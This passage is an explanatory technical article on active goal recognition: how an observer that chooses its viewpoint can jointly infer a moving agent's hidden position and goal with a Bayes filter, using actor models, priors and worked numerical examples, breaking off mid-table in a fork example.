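# Inferring an agent's hidden state and goal together when the observer's position decides what it sees

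## The problem: an actor, an observer and what each can see

Goal recognition is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from observations of its behaviour. Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied it since the 1980s for uses such as assistive robots, self-driving vehicles and surveillance. In most of that work, the observer is given the observations and only has to interpret them. But sometimes the observer sees the agent only now and then, from a viewpoint the observer controls. It then has to infer both where the agent is and where it is heading at the same time, and what it can learn about either depends on where it chose to look.

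Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, introduce the problem with a small example. An agent sets out from a known starting point towards one of two goals, green or purple. The observer can monitor a single cell of the map and learns only whether the agent passes through it. One cell lies on the best route to both goals. The agent will very probably cross it, but the crossing provides almost no evidence about the agent's goal, because it would have happened either way. Another cell lies only on the route to green. If the monitor there triggers, the agent is very likely heading for green. If it doesn't trigger, purple becomes more likely, since an agent bound for green would probably have set it off. Information gained from watching a place and not seeing the agent there is called negative evidence.

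In an example with invented numbers, the two goals are equally likely at the start, and the monitor is on the second cell, which a green-bound agent crosses with probability 0.8 and a purple-bound agent with probability 0.1. If the monitor is triggered, the probability of green rises from 0.5 to 0.89. If it stays silent, the probability of purple rises to 0.82. An observer that names the likelier goal will be right 85% of the time. If the monitor is instead on the shared cell, which both kinds of agent cross with probability 0.95, the probabilities stay at 0.5 whether or not it is triggered, and the observer will be right only half the time.

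These figures come from Bayes' rule. For each hypothesis, multiply its probability before the evidence by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to one:

$$P(g \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(o \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

One agent, the observer, watches another, the actor. The actor's state, $s$, is its situation in its own surroundings, such as its position and the direction it faces. The observer knows its own state, $u$. A goal is written $g$, and an observation, $o$, is whatever the sensor returns, including "not seen".

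The monitor example is easier than the general problem in that the observer knows where the actor started and gets one reading that covers the whole journey. If the start is unknown and the readings come step by step, silence has a second possible explanation. The actor may be heading for purple, or it may be heading for green and not have arrived yet. To compare these explanations, the observer has to reason about location and goal together.

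### Three models of a changing, hidden state

A process has the Markov property when its present state contains everything about the past that helps predict the next state. An actor's position alone usually lacks this property, because where the actor came from is a clue to where it is going. The actor's state and goal together have the property if the actor chooses each step based only on where it is and what it wants.

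A hidden Markov model describes a process of this kind whose state nobody can see directly. At each step, the hidden state produces an observation with probabilities that depend only on that state. One can compute the probability of each possible current state from the observations so far.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds a decision-maker. At each step the decision-maker receives an observation, picks an action and collects a reward. Its action can affect the hidden state and what it observes next. Since it cannot see the state, it acts on its belief, a probability distribution over the possible states that summarizes the history of actions and observations. In the watching problem, the observer is the decision-maker. Its actions change only its own position, and therefore what it sees, and do not affect the actor.

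### The formal problem

Zhang and colleagues define the problem in two layers. The first is the actor's planning problem $\langle s_0, \mathcal{E}_{actor}, g^* \rangle$, which consists of a starting state, an environment and a true goal. The environment $\mathcal{E}_{actor} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}^A, f^A \rangle$ consists of the states the actor can be in, the actions open to it, and a transition function giving the probability of each next state after each action. The second layer is the observer's problem, which contains the actor's environment and seven further items.

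The observer has its own states $\mathcal{U}$, starting state $u_0$, actions $\mathcal{A}^O$ and transition function $f^O$. It also has a set of possible observations $\mathcal{O}$ and a list of candidate goals $\mathcal{G}$ that includes the true one. Its observation function $f_{obs}(u, s, o)$ gives the probability of observation $o$ when the observer is in state $u$ and the actor is in state $s$. The table lists these pieces alongside the grid world from Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

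| Symbol | Meaning | In the grid world | Does the observer know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_t$ | Actor's state at step $t$ | Cell and facing direction | No |
| $g^*$ | Actor's true goal | One of three candidate cells | Only the list of candidates |
| $f^A$ | Effect of the actor's actions | Move forward, turn left, turn right, stay | Yes |
| $\pi^A$ | How the actor chooses actions | Cheapest path on a private map of costs | No, it has to assume a model |
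| $u_t$ | Observer's state | Cell and facing direction | Yes |
| $f_{obs}$ | What the sensor returns | Actor's position if in view, otherwise "not observed" | Yes |

The field of view in this grid world is a block of five cells by five in front of the observer, less any cells that an obstacle hides. An actor standing still in one cell therefore produces two different observations if the observer turns round between them. For that reason the definition makes the observation depend on both agents' states, and the observer has to remember its own path as well as its readings. The distribution that it maintains, the joint belief, is

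$$j_t(s, g) = \Pr(s_t = s \text{ and } g^* = g \mid o_0, \dots, o_t;\ u_0, \dots, u_t)$$

This is the probability that the actor is now in state $s$ and pursuing goal $g$, given every observation so far and the observer's state when it made each one. On an open 10-by-10 grid with four directions and three goals, the joint belief is a table of 1,200 numbers. Summing the entries for one goal over all the actor's states gives the goal belief, $b_t(g)$. The observer must update the table at each step and move so that the probability of the true goal becomes high early and stays high.

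Two separate distributions, one over places and one over goals, would be smaller but would lose the connection between place and goal. Suppose the actor is either in the east corridor on its way to green or in the west corridor on its way to purple, with equal probability. The observer looks down the whole east corridor and finds it empty. The joint belief then implies that the goal is purple. An observer with separate distributions would learn that the actor is in the west corridor but would still rate the goals at 50–50, because it had kept no record of which place went with which goal.

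Zhang and colleagues call $s$ the actor's internal state, but they mean its unseen situation in the grid, not what it thinks. For example, a person may walk to a café believing it is open when it has closed. The person's position is $s$, reaching the café is $g$, and the mistaken belief is a further hidden variable that the joint belief defined above leaves out. Masters and Vered (2021), in *What's the Context?*, a survey of the assumptions behind goal recognition, note that most methods give the actor and the observer the same model of the world. Where their models may differ, as when a machine watches a human, the recogniser needs a separate model of the actor's beliefs. The joint belief can include more variables. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Active Goal Recognition in Partially Observable Environments*, add a hidden behaviour type, so that the observer infers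 state, goal and type together. But that type stays fixed throughout an episode, whereas a belief changes as the actor sees new things, so adding beliefs would also require rules for how they change.

### Three meanings of partial observability

Masters and Vered list "partial observability" among the confusing terms in goal recognition. Writers use it both for gaps in a record of actions and for incomplete information within each observation. Noise is a separate complication, and failing to see the actor means something different in each case.

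Classical goal recognition works from a list of the actor's actions with some entries missing. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) define the observation percentage as $100 \cdot k/m$, where $m$ is the number of actions in the actor's plan and $k$ is the number the recogniser receives, all accurate and in the right order. They distinguish this from partial observability in a POMDP. In the benchmark they use, the missing actions are chosen at random. At 30% observability, the recogniser receives an average of 4.9 actions in a block-stacking problem, compared with 14.5 in the full record. Gaps made this way carry no information about the goal, because their probability is the same under every hypothesis and cancels in Bayes' rule.

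With noisy readings the actor never disappears, but each report of it is slightly wrong. Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, infer where pedestrians, vehicles and simulated robots are heading. The actor's state in their model is five numbers, two each for position and velocity and one for heading. At each step the observer receives

$$z_k = h(x_k) + \eta_k$$

where $h$ turns the true state $x_k$ into a measurement and $\eta_k$ is a random error from a bell-shaped distribution of known and constant spread. The observer has no position in this model, so it has no means of getting a better reading by moving. Masters and Vered warn that some papers also use "noise" for inefficient behaviour, such as a detour, and they recommend keeping the word for observations of things that did not happen. The distinction matters for anyone building a joint belief: a faulty reading belongs in the observation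 model, and a real detour belongs in the model of how the actor behaves.

A moving field of view works differently from both. In the grid world of Zhang and colleagues, a sighting is exact, but whether one occurs depends on where the two agents are. The result "not observed" has probability 0 if the actor is in a visible cell and 1 if it is anywhere else, so it rules out every cell in view. If the observer had faced the other way, the same result would have ruled out other cells. As with the silent monitor, the absence of a sighting is evidence, and an observer that treats it as missing data loses that information.

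One observation function can combine these cases. A camera might miss an actor in plain view one time in ten. If the observer thought there was an even chance that the actor was in view, an empty picture from this camera lowers that chance to 0.09 instead of to zero. A worse camera gives weaker negative evidence, and an empty picture from a camera that never detects anyone is as uninformative as a random gap.

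### The keyhole assumption

Everything so far assumes that the actor behaves as if nobody were watching. Masters and Vered give the traditional division of goal recognition into three types. In keyhole recognition, the actor is unaware of the observer, or at least unaffected by it. In intended recognition, the actor cooperates and tries to make its purpose clear. In deceptive recognition, it tries to hide its purpose or suggest a false one. Researchers assume keyhole recognition by default, often without saying so.

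Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that neither the actor's choice of actions nor the effect of those actions depends on the observer's state or actions, so $u$ appears in the observation function but not in the actor's dynamics. The observer can therefore compare two positions by what it would see from each, without considering whether the actor would notice it and take another route. Their example is a drone watching ground targets from high altitude. The assumption fits much less well when a robot follows a person around a kitchen, and actors that react need separate treatment.

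The assumption allows the observer to be active. An observer watching through a keyhole may move to another one, as long as the actor does not notice or does not care.

### From passive to active recognition

Early work on plan recognition, notably by Henry Kautz and James Allen in 1986, could list the plans that fitted an actor's behaviour but could not tell which was more probable. Probabilistic methods followed in the 1990s. By 2002 Bui, Venkatesh and West, in *Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model*, were inferring an actor's plans at several levels of detail from noisy observations of a hidden state, and testing their method on surveillance video. Joint inference about an actor's situation and purposes is therefore more than twenty years old. However, the observer in these methods could not choose its observations. Amato and Baisero (2019), in *Active Goal Recognition*,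 gave it that choice in a POMDP where the observer also has its own task. Shvo and McIlraith (2020), in a paper also titled *Active Goal Recognition*, had the observer plan tests that eliminate goals, without assigning the goals probabilities. The hidden state in Amato and Baisero's model already combines the observer's state, the actor's state and the actor's goal, and whether the observer sees the actor can already depend on where both of them are. The 2025 formulation of Zhang and colleagues is therefore less of a break than its new name suggests. It allows observations to be uncertain where Amato and Baisero's were exact, writes out the joint belief and its update, and gives the observer no task except recognition. The paper's experiments do not include uncertain observations, since movements and observations in its grid world are all deterministic.

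## Choosing the hidden variables and modelling the actor's behaviour

Even in a grid world where actions have deterministic effects, the observer does not know which action the actor will choose next. To predict the actor's movements, the designer has to decide which hidden variables to track, the initial probability of each combination, and how an actor with a given goal behaves. These decisions depend on one another. For example, if the joint belief leaves out an actor's dislike of walking beside walls, the designer has to model the resulting detours as random errors.

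### What the joint belief includes

Adding a variable to the joint belief multiplies the number of entries by the number of values that variable can take. The 1,200 entries for the open 10-by-10 grid become 4,800 if the belief also covers four kinds of behaviour. For a 20-by-20 grid, the same addition raises the number of entries from 4,800 to 19,200.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues add their behaviour type because people with the same goal may go about it differently: one walks straight to the coffee machine, while another checks their email first. The type, $\tau$, changes the probabilities with which the actor chooses its actions. The observer then maintains a typed belief,

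$$j_t(s, g, \tau) = \Pr(\text{state } s,\ \text{goal } g,\ \text{type } \tau \mid o_0, \dots, o_t;\ u_0, \dots, u_t)$$

and sums it over states and types to get the goal belief. With only one type, it is the ordinary joint belief. The paper's tests use four types, and its overview diagram labels one of them "Hate Wall".

Suppose the actor swings wide of a wall. An actor heading for purple would do this with probability 0.8 whatever its type, while one heading for green would do it with probability 0.8 if it hates walls but only 0.1 if it doesn't mind them. The swing raises the probability of purple from 0.5 to 0.89 for an observer that assumes no actor minds walls, but only to 0.64 for one that gives the two types equal probability. If later moves show that the actor does hate walls, the swing no longer favours purple, and an observer that tracked goal and type jointly will correct its belief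 about the goal.

A small set of types can also stand in for a set of possibilities too large to list. In the 2025 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the actors have private cost maps. If each of 100 cells could have one of three costs, there would be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ possible maps. Using four types makes the problem manageable, but an actor whose habits match none of them will still look erratic.

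Both forms of the belief treat the goal as fixed. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) compared several models of how people infer the goals of animated figures moving through mazes. One model let the figure change its goal after any action. This adds no entries to the table, which already includes the goal, but it requires a rule for moving probability between goals. Another model let the figure visit a subgoal first. The mazes had 17 by 9 squares and three marked goals, so allowing one optional subgoal on any square turns three hypotheses into as many as 462. The model in *Goal Identification Control Using an Information Entropy-Based Goal Uncertainty Metric* includes a variable for whether the actor has finished with its current goal, and the chance of a new goal depends on that variable.

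The assumed rate of goal changes matters more when the actor is often out of sight. Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, infer which object a person is steering a robot arm towards, and set the probability of a new goal to 0.1 at each step. Their robot receives the person's joystick commands throughout, so new evidence quickly replaces the old. If an observer loses sight of its actor and gets no new evidence, then with two goals and the same rate, a goal belief of 0.99 falls to 0.55 after ten steps. To allow for changes of mind, a designer therefore needs a rate that suits both the step length and the time the actor may spend unseen.

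### Priors over goals and starting states

Before the first observation, the observer needs a probability for every entry in the table. The simplest choice is to make all goals equally likely, as Jain and Argall do. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) do the same when predicting where people will walk.

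Another option is to favour goals that are easy to reach. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses the prior

$$P(g \mid s_0) \propto \frac{1}{C(g)}$$

where $C(g)$ is the cost of the shortest plan from the start $s_0$ to the goal. If green is 4 steps away and purple 12, green begins with probability 0.75. This prior depends on where the actor starts. An observer that doesn't know the start has to work out the prior for each possible start and weight it by that start's probability, so place and goal are connected before it has seen anything. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) instead specifies one prior for the goal and another for the starting state. Separate priors suit an experiment that draws the start and the goal independently. They suit an office less well, since people who begin near the kitchen may be there for a reason.

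A model can also favour short plans without a special prior. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) infer goals from tasks made up of smaller tasks, such as making soup. Their observer does not know how far the actor has got, so it spreads probability over every possible stopping point in a plan. If all stopping points are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/6 in a plan of 5 actions, since the actor may have completed none, and 1/12 in a plan of 11. Two observed actions that fit the beginning of both plans therefore favour the shorter by two to one. They note that people show a similar preference, which earlier work had added by hand as a prior over goals. A designer who combined that prior with this method would risk counting the preference twice.

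Zhang, Ip and colleagues include the starting state in the problem definition, as is usual in goal recognition. An observer that arrives late or starts by facing the wrong way doesn't know that state. Suppose a corridor has cells numbered 0 to 14, with a green goal at cell 0 and a purple goal at cell 14. The actor always walks towards its goal at one cell per step. The observer first sees it after two steps, at cell 7, with a sensor that reports the actor's cell but not its heading. If the observer knows that the actor started at cell 5, the goal must be purple. If every start was equally likely, the sighting provides no evidence about the goal, because a purple-bound actor from cell 5 and a green-bound actor from cell 9 would both be at cell 7. The next sighting, at cell 6 or cell 8, will show which goal the actor is walking towards.

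The prior over starts can therefore act as evidence about the goal. If the observer had thought cell 5 four times as likely a start as cell 9, the first sighting would have raised the probability of purple from 0.5 to 0.8. A mistaken assumption about the start would then have made the goal belief wrong too. Zhang and colleagues faced the same problem when they adapted a passive method that normally needs a known start. Their version adds up the extra distance the actor travels between consecutive sightings, compared with the shortest route to each goal, so the first sighting only supplies a starting point.

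### From a goal to the next state

The joint belief needs the probability that an actor in state $s$ with goal $g$ will next be in state $s'$. The actor model gives the probability of each action, and the environment gives the effect of each action. Zhang and colleagues combine them by summing over actions:

$$P(s' \mid s, g) = \sum_{a} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\hat{\pi}^A(a \mid s, g)$$

The hat on $\hat{\pi}^A$ marks it as the observer's assumption about the actor's policy, which may differ from the real one. Suppose the model gives "forward" a probability of 0.7 and "turn left", "turn right" and "stay" 0.1 each, and that one in ten attempts to move forward fails and leaves the actor where it was. The actor then moves to the next cell with probability 0.63, turns left or right with probability 0.1 each, and remains as it was with probability 0.17 (0.1 from choosing to stay plus 0.07 from failing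 to move).

Many methods omit the sum because the observer can see what the actor did. Lu and colleagues recover each action from two successive positions, and they point out that this works only for certain models of movement, a requirement that earlier papers had not stated. An observer with a moving field of view often does not see the actor at two successive positions. The sum lets it spread its belief over every state the actor might have reached while out of sight.

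The actor's actions could have any probabilities, as long as they depend on the goal. Otherwise, watching the actor move would provide no evidence about where it was going.

### The epsilon-greedy rule

In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues assume an epsilon-greedy actor. With probability $1 - \epsilon$, the actor takes the best action for its goal. Otherwise it picks one of its $n$ actions at random, which may be the best one. The best action therefore has probability $1 - \epsilon + \epsilon/n$, and each of the others has probability $\epsilon/n$. With four actions and $\epsilon = 0.2$, these probabilities are 0.85 and 0.05, so a move that is best for green but not for purple multiplies the odds of green over purple by 17.

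The rule is easy to compute because the observer only needs to know the best action in each state for each goal, which one search outwards from each goal can find. Ties need some care because an open grid often has several equally short routes. If the program labels only one of two equally good actions as best, it treats the other as a mistake and gives it a probability of 0.05. If the two actions share the probability, each gets 0.45.

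If $\epsilon$ is zero, one unexpected move will reduce a goal's probability to zero, and no later evidence can raise it.

### The Boltzmann rule

Under the epsilon-greedy rule, a slightly longer route and a walk in the opposite direction are equally likely mistakes. The Boltzmann rule makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

$$\hat{\pi}^A(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{-\beta\,C_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta\,C_g(s,a')}}$$

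Here $C_g(s,a)$ is the expected cost of reaching $g$ if the actor takes action $a$ now and acts optimally afterwards. The parameter $\beta$ sets how consistently the actor chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large it almost always takes the best action. Baker and colleagues used this rule to model how people interpret movement, and much of robotics has adopted it, usually with a value to maximise instead of a cost.

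In the corridor, a step away from the goal costs 2 more than a step towards it, because the actor has to come back. If those are the only two actions, the better one has probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\beta}}$$

which is 0.88 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.60 at $\beta = 0.2$. A step towards green is also a step away from purple. Seeing one therefore multiplies the odds on green by 0.88/0.12, or about 7.4, in the first case, and by 0.60/0.40, or about 1.5, in the second. Starting from even odds, an observer needs two such steps to reach 95% confidence at $\beta = 1$ and eight at $\beta = 0.2$. If the actor can also stay put at a cost of 1, the probability of the better step at $\beta = 1$ falls to 0.67, but the factor of 7.4 doesn't change.

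The cost of an action must depend on where the action leads. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) adds the length of a person's next step to the straight-line distance that remains to the goal after it. In the example given by Lu and colleagues, the term containing the goal is the squared distance to it from the person's current position. As written, that term is the same for every action and cancels in the Boltzmann rule, so the modelled person's choices don't depend on the goal. Measuring the distance from the position after the step fixes this.

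Under the Boltzmann rule, a single move that is very bad for one goal can determine which goal the observer infers, even if the actor made it by mistake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a compromise for modelling human judgements, in which a person follows the Boltzmann rule 90% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. The table applies the same idea to movement. It gives the factor by which one move changes the odds between two goals when the actor has two possible actions and the observed one is better for one goal and worse by the same amount for the other.

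| Actor model | Costs differ by 2 | Costs differ by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 9 | 9 |
| Boltzmann, $\beta = 1$ | 7.4 | 22,026 |
| Boltzmann, $\beta = 0.2$ | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| Boltzmann with $\beta = 1$, but 10% random choices | 5.4 | 19 |

All of these models treat each mistake as independent of the others. Real mistakes often come in runs, as when someone walks down a dead end and has to come back. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models this with an actor that plans only a limited way ahead, follows its partial plan, and then plans again. Such an actor can backtrack after following a plan that looked good at the time. The observer must then also infer the actor's current plan, a hidden variable with far more possible values than a behaviour type.

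### Setting or inferring the parameter

A designer with recordings of actors whose goals are known can fit the parameter to the recordings. For the epsilon-greedy rule, the designer only needs to count mistakes. If there are four actions and 15% of moves are not the best available, $\epsilon$ is 0.2, since a quarter of the random choices are right by chance. For the Boltzmann rule, Jain and Argall ran a pilot experiment and chose $\beta = 0.045$, the value that best predicted people's goals as measured by log-loss, a penalty that is large when the true goal has a low probability.

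Baker and colleagues found that a $\beta$ of 2.0, with a goal-change probability of 0.25, best matched their participants' ratings in one experiment. This $\beta$ is over forty times the value for Jain and Argall's joystick users, but the two can't be compared directly because the studies measured cost differently. A straight step in Baker and colleagues' mazes cost 1, whereas Jain and Argall scored each joystick command by the angle between it and the command an automatic controller would have given. Doubling every cost and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a value of $\beta$ is meaningful only with its unit of cost. For the same reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, nobody can estimate $\beta$ from choices alone without a known reward for calibration. In goal recognition, the designer usually avoids this problem by fixing the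 costs first. Baker and colleagues' values also describe how people judge moving figures, whereas an actor model needs to describe how the actors themselves move.

Without recordings, the observer can infer $\beta$ as it watches. Fisac and colleagues do this for a small drone flying around a person walking to a known destination. The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten values of $\beta$ and updates them with Bayes' rule after every step. If the person goes around a coffee spill that the drone doesn't know about, low values become more probable and the predictions spread out. The authors therefore interpret $\beta$ as confidence in the model and make no claim about how rational the person is. They also let the probabilities drift back towards being equal over time, so recent steps count for more.

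When the destination is unknown, the observer has to infer $\beta$ and the goal together, because a person walking away from green may be heading purposefully for purple or wandering towards green. Lu and colleagues keep a probability for every pair of goal and $\beta$, with $\beta$ equal to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. Suppose that in the corridor $\beta$ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1, and the observer sees three steps towards purple. The probability of purple rises to 0.93. It would be 0.998 if the observer assumed $\beta = 1$, and 0.77 if it assumed $\beta = 0.2$. The most probable explanation is a purposeful actor heading for purple, but if the goal is green, the actor is almost certainly wandering.

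Adding three values of $\beta$ to the joint belief triples the table from 1,200 entries to 3,600. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) avoids this by computing a single best estimate of $\beta$ for each goal. The estimate is proportional to the elapsed time divided by how much more the actor's path costs than the best path to that goal. If the path costs 2 units more than the best path to green and 10 units more than the best path to purple, the estimate for green is five times as high.

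If the designer has to guess a single value for $\beta$, a low guess is usually safer. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that a higher assumed value makes the learner more confident, and in its simulations overestimating $\beta$ harmed the results more than underestimating it. The learner inferred people's preferences from several kinds of feedback, not from glimpses of a moving actor, but it used the same rule for choices. For an observer that has to recognise the goal early, a low guess has the drawback that it can delay recognition, as the difference between two steps and eight shows.

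### Learning the actor model from trajectories

The rules so far require someone to specify what the actor prefers to avoid. Another option is to learn the probabilities of its actions from examples. Zhang, Huang and colleagues do this with a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text. They fine-tuned it on recorded trajectories labelled with the actor's goal and behaviour type. Given a picture of the grid and a text description of a goal and type, it predicts the probabilities of the actor's next actions. These replace $\hat{\pi}^A$ in the sum over actions, and the rest of the belief update stays the same.

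Without goal labels, a network could learn to predict where people go next but not how that prediction changes with the goal, which is the evidence the observer needs. Using a learned model also means assuming that the new actor resembles those in the recordings, rather than that actors are roughly rational. For Baker and colleagues, one advantage of the rational model is that it can make predictions in new surroundings without a large set of earlier observations.

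Running a large network is slow, and the less the observer knows about the actor, the more predictions it needs. If the actor could be anywhere on an open 10-by-10 grid, the observer would need a prediction for each combination of cell, heading, goal and type, or 4,800 at every step. Once the observer sees the actor's cell and heading, only 12 combinations of goal and type remain. Zhang, Huang and colleagues therefore use the network only when the actor is visible, and accept its prediction only when its confidence is high. This confidence requirement improved recognition in most of their tests.

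In all other cases, the observer uses a simple rule based on distance. For example, in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a person's next position is more probable the closer it is to the goal, and $\beta$ controls how much more. Such a rule takes almost no computation, but with straight-line distances it ignores walls, so an actor walking around an obstacle will seem to be heading away from its goal.

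One problem with switching between two models is that the observer's description of the actor's behaviour changes whenever the actor leaves its view, even though, under the keyhole assumption, the actor behaves the same way whether or not the observer can see it. The confidence test can also distort the goal belief if the observer applies it to each goal separately. If the network is confident about green but not about purple, the observer will compare a probability from the network with one from the distance rule, and the belief may shift only because the two models spread their probabilities differently. Using the network for all the goals or for none of them at each step would prevent this.

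## Updating the joint belief, step by step

Once the observer has a prior over the actor's state and goal and a model of how the actor behaves, it can update the joint belief by repeating two operations. It predicts where the actor may have moved since the last step, then corrects that prediction using the new reading and the position the reading was taken from. Roboticists call this general method a Bayes filter, and Zhang and colleagues derive their update in this form.

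A filter merges all the paths that lead to the same state under the same goal, so an update takes no longer at step 500 than at step 1. Without this merging, the observer would have to add up the probabilities of every path the actor could have taken. With four actions, there are about a trillion sequences of 20 actions from each starting state. The observer can also discard its old readings, provided it accounted for its own position when it processed each one. *Adaptive Sensing beyond Non-Adaptive Information Limits* (2026), which covers sensors that choose each setting based on earlier measurements, describes the belief as a sufficient statistic, meaning that it keeps all the information in the history about the hidden quantity.

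### Prediction

Suppose the observer has the joint belief from the previous step, $j_{t-1}$. For each goal, it moves the probability in each state to the states the actor could reach next:

$$\bar{j}_t(s, g) = \sum_{s'} P(s \mid s', g)\, j_{t-1}(s', g)$$

Here $s'$ is the actor's state at the previous step, and $P(s \mid s', g)$ comes from the actor model and the effects of the actor's actions. The bar marks a belief that does not yet include the reading at step $t$.

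The equation starts from the law of total probability. The actor must have been somewhere at the previous step, so the observer can sum over its possible previous states. The rest of the equation relies on three assumptions. The Markov property means that the next state depends only on the present state and the goal. The keyhole assumption means that the observer's state does not affect the actor's movement, so $u$ does not appear. The third assumption is that the actor's goal stays fixed, so the goal is the same on both sides. If the goal could change, the observer would also have to sum over the previous goal.

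Prediction moves probability between places but never between goals, so the goal belief stays the same. It sends the probability attached to different goals to different places, so the next reading can help tell the goals apart. The behaviour type added by Zhang, Huang and colleagues enters the calculation only in this step, through the transition probability.

### Correction

The observer now multiplies each entry by the probability of the actual reading if that entry were true, and rescales the table so that it adds up to one:

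$$j_t(s, g) = \frac{P(o_t \mid s, u_t)\;\bar{j}_t(s, g)}{\sum_{s', g'} P(o_t \mid s', u_t)\;\bar{j}_t(s', g')}$$

The denominator is the probability that the observer gave to this reading before it arrived. To get the goal belief, the observer sums over states:

$$b_t(g) = \sum_{s} j_t(s, g)$$

At the very first step there is nothing to predict from, so the observer applies the correction directly to its prior.

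$P(o_t \mid s, u_t)$ does not include the goal because Zhang and colleagues assume that, given the current states of both agents, a reading does not depend on the goal, the earlier readings or the observer's earlier positions. For example, a person in a corridor looks the same to a camera whatever their goal is. The reading is therefore direct evidence only about the actor's state, but it also changes the belief about the goal because the joint belief links states to goals.

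Some sensors respond to the actor's actions as well as its position. A microphone, for example, can pick up a door opening. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) allows for this by letting the reading depend on the actor's latest action. The observer then has to weight each possible action by the probability of the reading before summing over actions. The paper studies an actor that knows it is being watched and chooses its behaviour accordingly, but its observer does the same kind of calculation. Once the observer has assumed a policy for the actor, it faces a hidden Markov model whose hidden state can include the goal.

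### Why the observer's own moves are not evidence

An observer usually chooses where to look based on what it has already seen. If it turns right because the left seemed empty, its new position is related to where the actor probably is. The observer should not count the turn as further evidence, because its belief already accounts for the observations that led to the turn.

Let $h$ stand for the record up to the previous step, containing all readings and all the observer's states. The probability that the actor is now in state $s$ with goal $g$, that the observer moves to $u_t$, and that it then receives $o_t$ is

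$$P(s, g, u_t, o_t \mid h) = \bar{j}_t(s, g)\; P(u_t \mid s, g, h)\; P(o_t \mid s, u_t)$$

The middle factor is the probability of the observer's move. If the observer chooses using only the record, and the actor does not affect where that choice takes it, this factor has the same value $k$ for every state and goal. Bayes' rule then gives

$$j_t(s, g) = \frac{k\; P(o_t \mid s, u_t)\;\bar{j}_t(s, g)}{k \sum_{s', g'} P(o_t \mid s', u_t)\;\bar{j}_t(s', g')}$$

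and $k$ cancels. The observer's position remains in the calculation, but only in the observation model, where it determines what the reading means. Zhang and colleagues drop $u_t$ from the predicted belief at this point without giving a reason, and this cancellation supplies one.

The same result appears in work on bandit problems, in which a player chooses among slot machines with unknown payout rates. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves that two players who have made the same choices and received the same payouts should hold the same beliefs about the machines, whatever strategies they followed. The proof works round by round and, as above, cancels the probability of the player's choice. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) reaches an update of the same form by treating an agent's actions as interventions. The agent sets its actions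 itself, so it should not treat them as evidence, and only the probabilities of the observations remain in the formula.

The cancellation fails if the observer's movements carry information that is not in the record. Suppose a guard who knows the actor's goal steers the camera, pointing it right nine times in ten if the goal is on the right and one time in ten if it is on the left. When the camera swings right, the odds on the right-hand goal should rise ninefold before any picture arrives. The cancellation also fails if the actor can block the observer's path. A failed step forward is then evidence about where the actor is, and the observer should treat it as a reading.

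The observer's first position needs similar care. *Monte-Carlo utility estimates for Bayesian reinforcement learning* (2013) states that the prior must be independent of the policy. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the program places the observer at a set distance from the actor, facing the actor. The observer's starting direction is therefore a clue to the actor's location, even in the harder settings where the actor begins out of view. An observer that knew this rule could concentrate its prior on cells ahead of it at that distance. Zhang and colleagues tell the observer nothing about the actor except the candidate goals, so it does not use this clue.

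In ordinary robot navigation, the robot is estimating its own position, so a command to drive forward belongs in the prediction. Here the observer is estimating the state of another agent that does not react to it, so the observer's movements affect only the correction. The table lists the assumptions behind the whole update.

| Operation | Assumption | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The next state depends only on the present state and the goal | The actor is following a half-finished plan |
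| Prediction | The actor does not react to the observer | The actor turns back when it sees a camera |
| Prediction | The goal stays the same | The actor changes its mind |
| Correction | The reading depends only on the two agents' present states | A parked cart blocks the same view for several steps |
| Correction | The observer's move depends only on the record | Someone who can see the actor steers the camera |

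### A fork in the path

In an example small enough to work by hand, the actor starts at a fork and has either goal L, down the left branch, or goal R, down the right. The two goals are equally likely. At each step, an actor at the fork stays there with probability 0.2, enters the branch that leads to its goal with probability 0.7, and enters the other branch with probability 0.1. Once in a branch, it stays there. The observer can watch the fork, the left branch or the right branch. Its sensor detects an actor in the watched place with probability 0.8 and gives a false alarm with probability 0.05 when the actor is elsewhere.

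The observer watches the left branch at the first step, and the sensor stays silent. The probability of silence is 0.2 if the actor is in the left branch and 0.95 if it is anywhere else.

| Actor's state | Goal | Predicted | Probability of silence | Product | New joint belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | L | 0.100 | 0.95 | 0.0950 | 0.146 |
| Left branch | L | 0.350 | 0.20 | 0.0700 | 0.108 |
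| Right branch | L | 0.050 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.073 |
| Fork | R | 0.100 | 0.95 | 0.0950 | 0.146 |
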